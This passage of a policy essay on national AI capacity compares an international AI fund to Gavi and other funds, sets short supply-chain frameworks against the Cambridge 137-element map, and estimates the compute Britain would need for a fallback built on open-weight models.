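To find out how an international AI fund should work, Velasco and colleagues compared nine existing funds, including the vaccine alliance Gavi, the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, and the Green Climate Fund. They chose funds with different purposes, reasoning that a feature shared by very different successful funds may work for AI too. They recommend that no donor hold more than 20 percent of the votes, that donors replenish the fund every three to five years, and that the fund keep enough cash for 12 months. Each country would write its own investment case, and independent experts would review it before the first payment.

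The paper acknowledges that its framework is "informed by analogical reasoning, not a validated model", and that no published research shows which kinds of financing build AI capacity in poor countries or in what order to invest. The analogy is weakest for compute. A childhood vaccine can protect someone for decades, but AI chips may last only three to seven years, so a fund that is refilled every five years might have to replace everything it bought the first time.

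They also leave out human capital because it "cuts across all three pillars" and needs a study of its own. Sastry and colleagues had instead added people to their list. A poor country that follows the three-part plan closely could waste money by finishing a data center before it has trained anyone to run it.

The sums are also much smaller than those in the United States. African leaders proposed a $60 billion fund for AI at a summit in Kigali in April 2025. If they raised all of it and spent it only on the one-gigawatt sites described earlier, it would pay for about one and a third of them. Rwanda and the Gates Foundation announced a $7.5 million center for using AI in health, farming and education.

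### The 137-part map

Cambridge researchers Liu and Turobov (2026) use a much longer list. Their *AI supply chain country report* divides the AI supply chain into 14 layers and 137 elements, from helium and chip design to data centers and technical standards. They compared this map with 117 policy documents from most of 47 countries and territories, the EU and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

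They recorded two kinds of supply chain position for each country. A country has the first kind if a company headquartered there supplies an element, wherever the factory is, and the second if the work takes place on its territory, whoever owns the factory. Vietnam, for example, has one position through its own companies but hosts four on its territory, including packaging and testing chips, the steps that turn a finished piece of silicon into a part that a computer maker can use.

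The longer map shows that other countries already depend on work done in Vietnam, which gives its government something to build on or bargain with. On a triad scorecard, Vietnam would look weak, and the obvious advice would be to buy more compute. But foreign companies run most of the work in Vietnam and could move it, so Liu and Turobov warn that neither kind of position proves that a government controls anything.

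Governments seem to overlook many of these positions. About a third of the references in the documents concern just four of the 137 elements: public subsidies, standards, rules on where data may be kept, and national or specialist datasets. About 45 elements, a third of the total, don't appear in any document. In some countries, what the government holds differs from what it names in its policy.

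The method partly explains this result. Policy documents are bound to mention subsidies and standards because governments provide these themselves. A government may also know that its companies make some specialized chemical but see no reason to discuss it in an AI strategy. The finding is more worrying where a government wants influence over AI and hasn't noticed that it already has some.

### Three inputs or 137?

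Three inputs are easy for a minister to remember in a meeting, and Buchanan wrote for such readers. But the single word "compute" covers chip designs, lithography machines, memory, packaging, cooling and much else, so policymakers can overlook important parts. American officials, for example, restricted AI chips two years before they restricted high-bandwidth memory.

The Cambridge map would have included such a component, but it would not have shown that this one mattered more than the others. A simple count gives the Netherlands one position for lithography machines that nobody else can make, the same as another country gets for something that a dozen countries sell. The country profiles do cover how concentrated the suppliers are, but someone still has to decide which of the 137 elements deserve attention this year.

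Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* uses a list of intermediate length, which runs from raw materials and energy through chips, cloud computing and models to telecom networks and the devices people use. It includes companies that a triad would miss, such as makers of gas turbines and older kinds of chips, and estimates how strong the United States, its allies and China are in each layer. These estimates make it more useful for setting priorities than a plain list, although a layer that looks strong overall can still depend on one supplier for one part.

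A government can reasonably use both the short and long lists. It can explain its strategy with a handful of inputs and have specialists check a much longer list for inputs that have only one supplier. Using the short list for that check, or giving ministers the long one, causes problems.

### Countries that won't train a frontier model

Späth argues that most governments are wrong to join the contest between the United States and China over who has the best models and the most compute. Other countries can't win it, and mostly don't need to, because models good enough for their purposes are available without building one at home. Since one or two companies dominate each of several layers of the supply chain, no other country can become independent at every layer. In his view, each has to choose among forms of "managed dependency".

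The World Economic Forum estimates in a paper that the United States and China receive around 65 percent of worldwide investment in AI, according to Digital Watch's *WEF paper warns of widening AI investment gap*. It advises smaller economies to specialize, pool their computing capacity with neighbors, or get access through partners. The IndiaAI Mission's five-year budget is about what Amazon plans to invest every two days in 2026.

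But dependence has become riskier. In July 2026 a British parliamentary committee argued that recent US restrictions showed how a foreign power could cut off access to key technologies (*UK scientists at risk of losing AI access ‘at a whim’*, Times Higher Education, 2026). George Williamson, head of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, wants the country to have its own AI for the same reason (Stan, *UK can’t rely on AI that could be switched off*, 2026). The government's scientific advisers have warned that Britain could become a "high-value AI customer" (Daws, *Council for Science and Technology urges UK AI sovereignty plan*, 2026).

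SC Media UK's *Breaking Down The UK Government's AI Sovereignty Plan* puts the cost of the plan at £1.1 billion, which can buy some protection but not independence. The Bennett School of Public Policy (2025) had already asked whether £2 billion of earlier British investments and a technology partnership with the United States amounted to sovereignty or managed dependence. Brookings (2026) argues that no country can fully separate itself from the research, supply chains and data that AI depends on, and that some attempts may backfire.

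A more realistic aim is a fallback. Suppose that Britain lost access to every foreign AI service but had already downloaded an open-weight model like DeepSeek V3. On the assumptions used earlier, one H100 can answer a few questions a day from 23,000 people, so the whole country would need

69 million / 23,000 = 3,000 H100s

This is well within Britain's means, but agents that work all day for ten million employees would take about 430,000 H100s. So a country can protect itself fairly cheaply against losing chatbots, but protection gets much more expensive as its economy comes to rely on agents.

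The fallback also depends on somebody continuing to publish good open models. Späth calls the way these models catch up within months a "rubber-band dynamic" and expects it to end if companies manage to stop others from copying their best systems. Many of the leading open models are Chinese, so if American chip controls and safeguards against distillation slow Chinese laboratories, they will also hold back everyone abroad who relies on those models.

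A government in this position would get more from a list of questions like these than from a ranking of its compute, data and algorithms:

- Which foreign companies or governments could cut off a service that its hospitals, banks or armed forces depend on?
- Which model could take over, and are there enough chips in the country to run it?
- Who can adapt a model to the local language, laws and records?
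- What does the country supply that others would find hard to replace?

The triad helps with the second question and partly with the third. It helps least with everyday uses, where a country may need very little compute, data or algorithms. ai@cam (2026), a Cambridge University program, describes how researchers from Liverpool and Cambridge helped staff at South Cambridgeshire's local council build planning tools that the staff design and maintain themselves. Work like this requires people who know how a planning office works and have time to improve it, but it doesn't require a frontier model.
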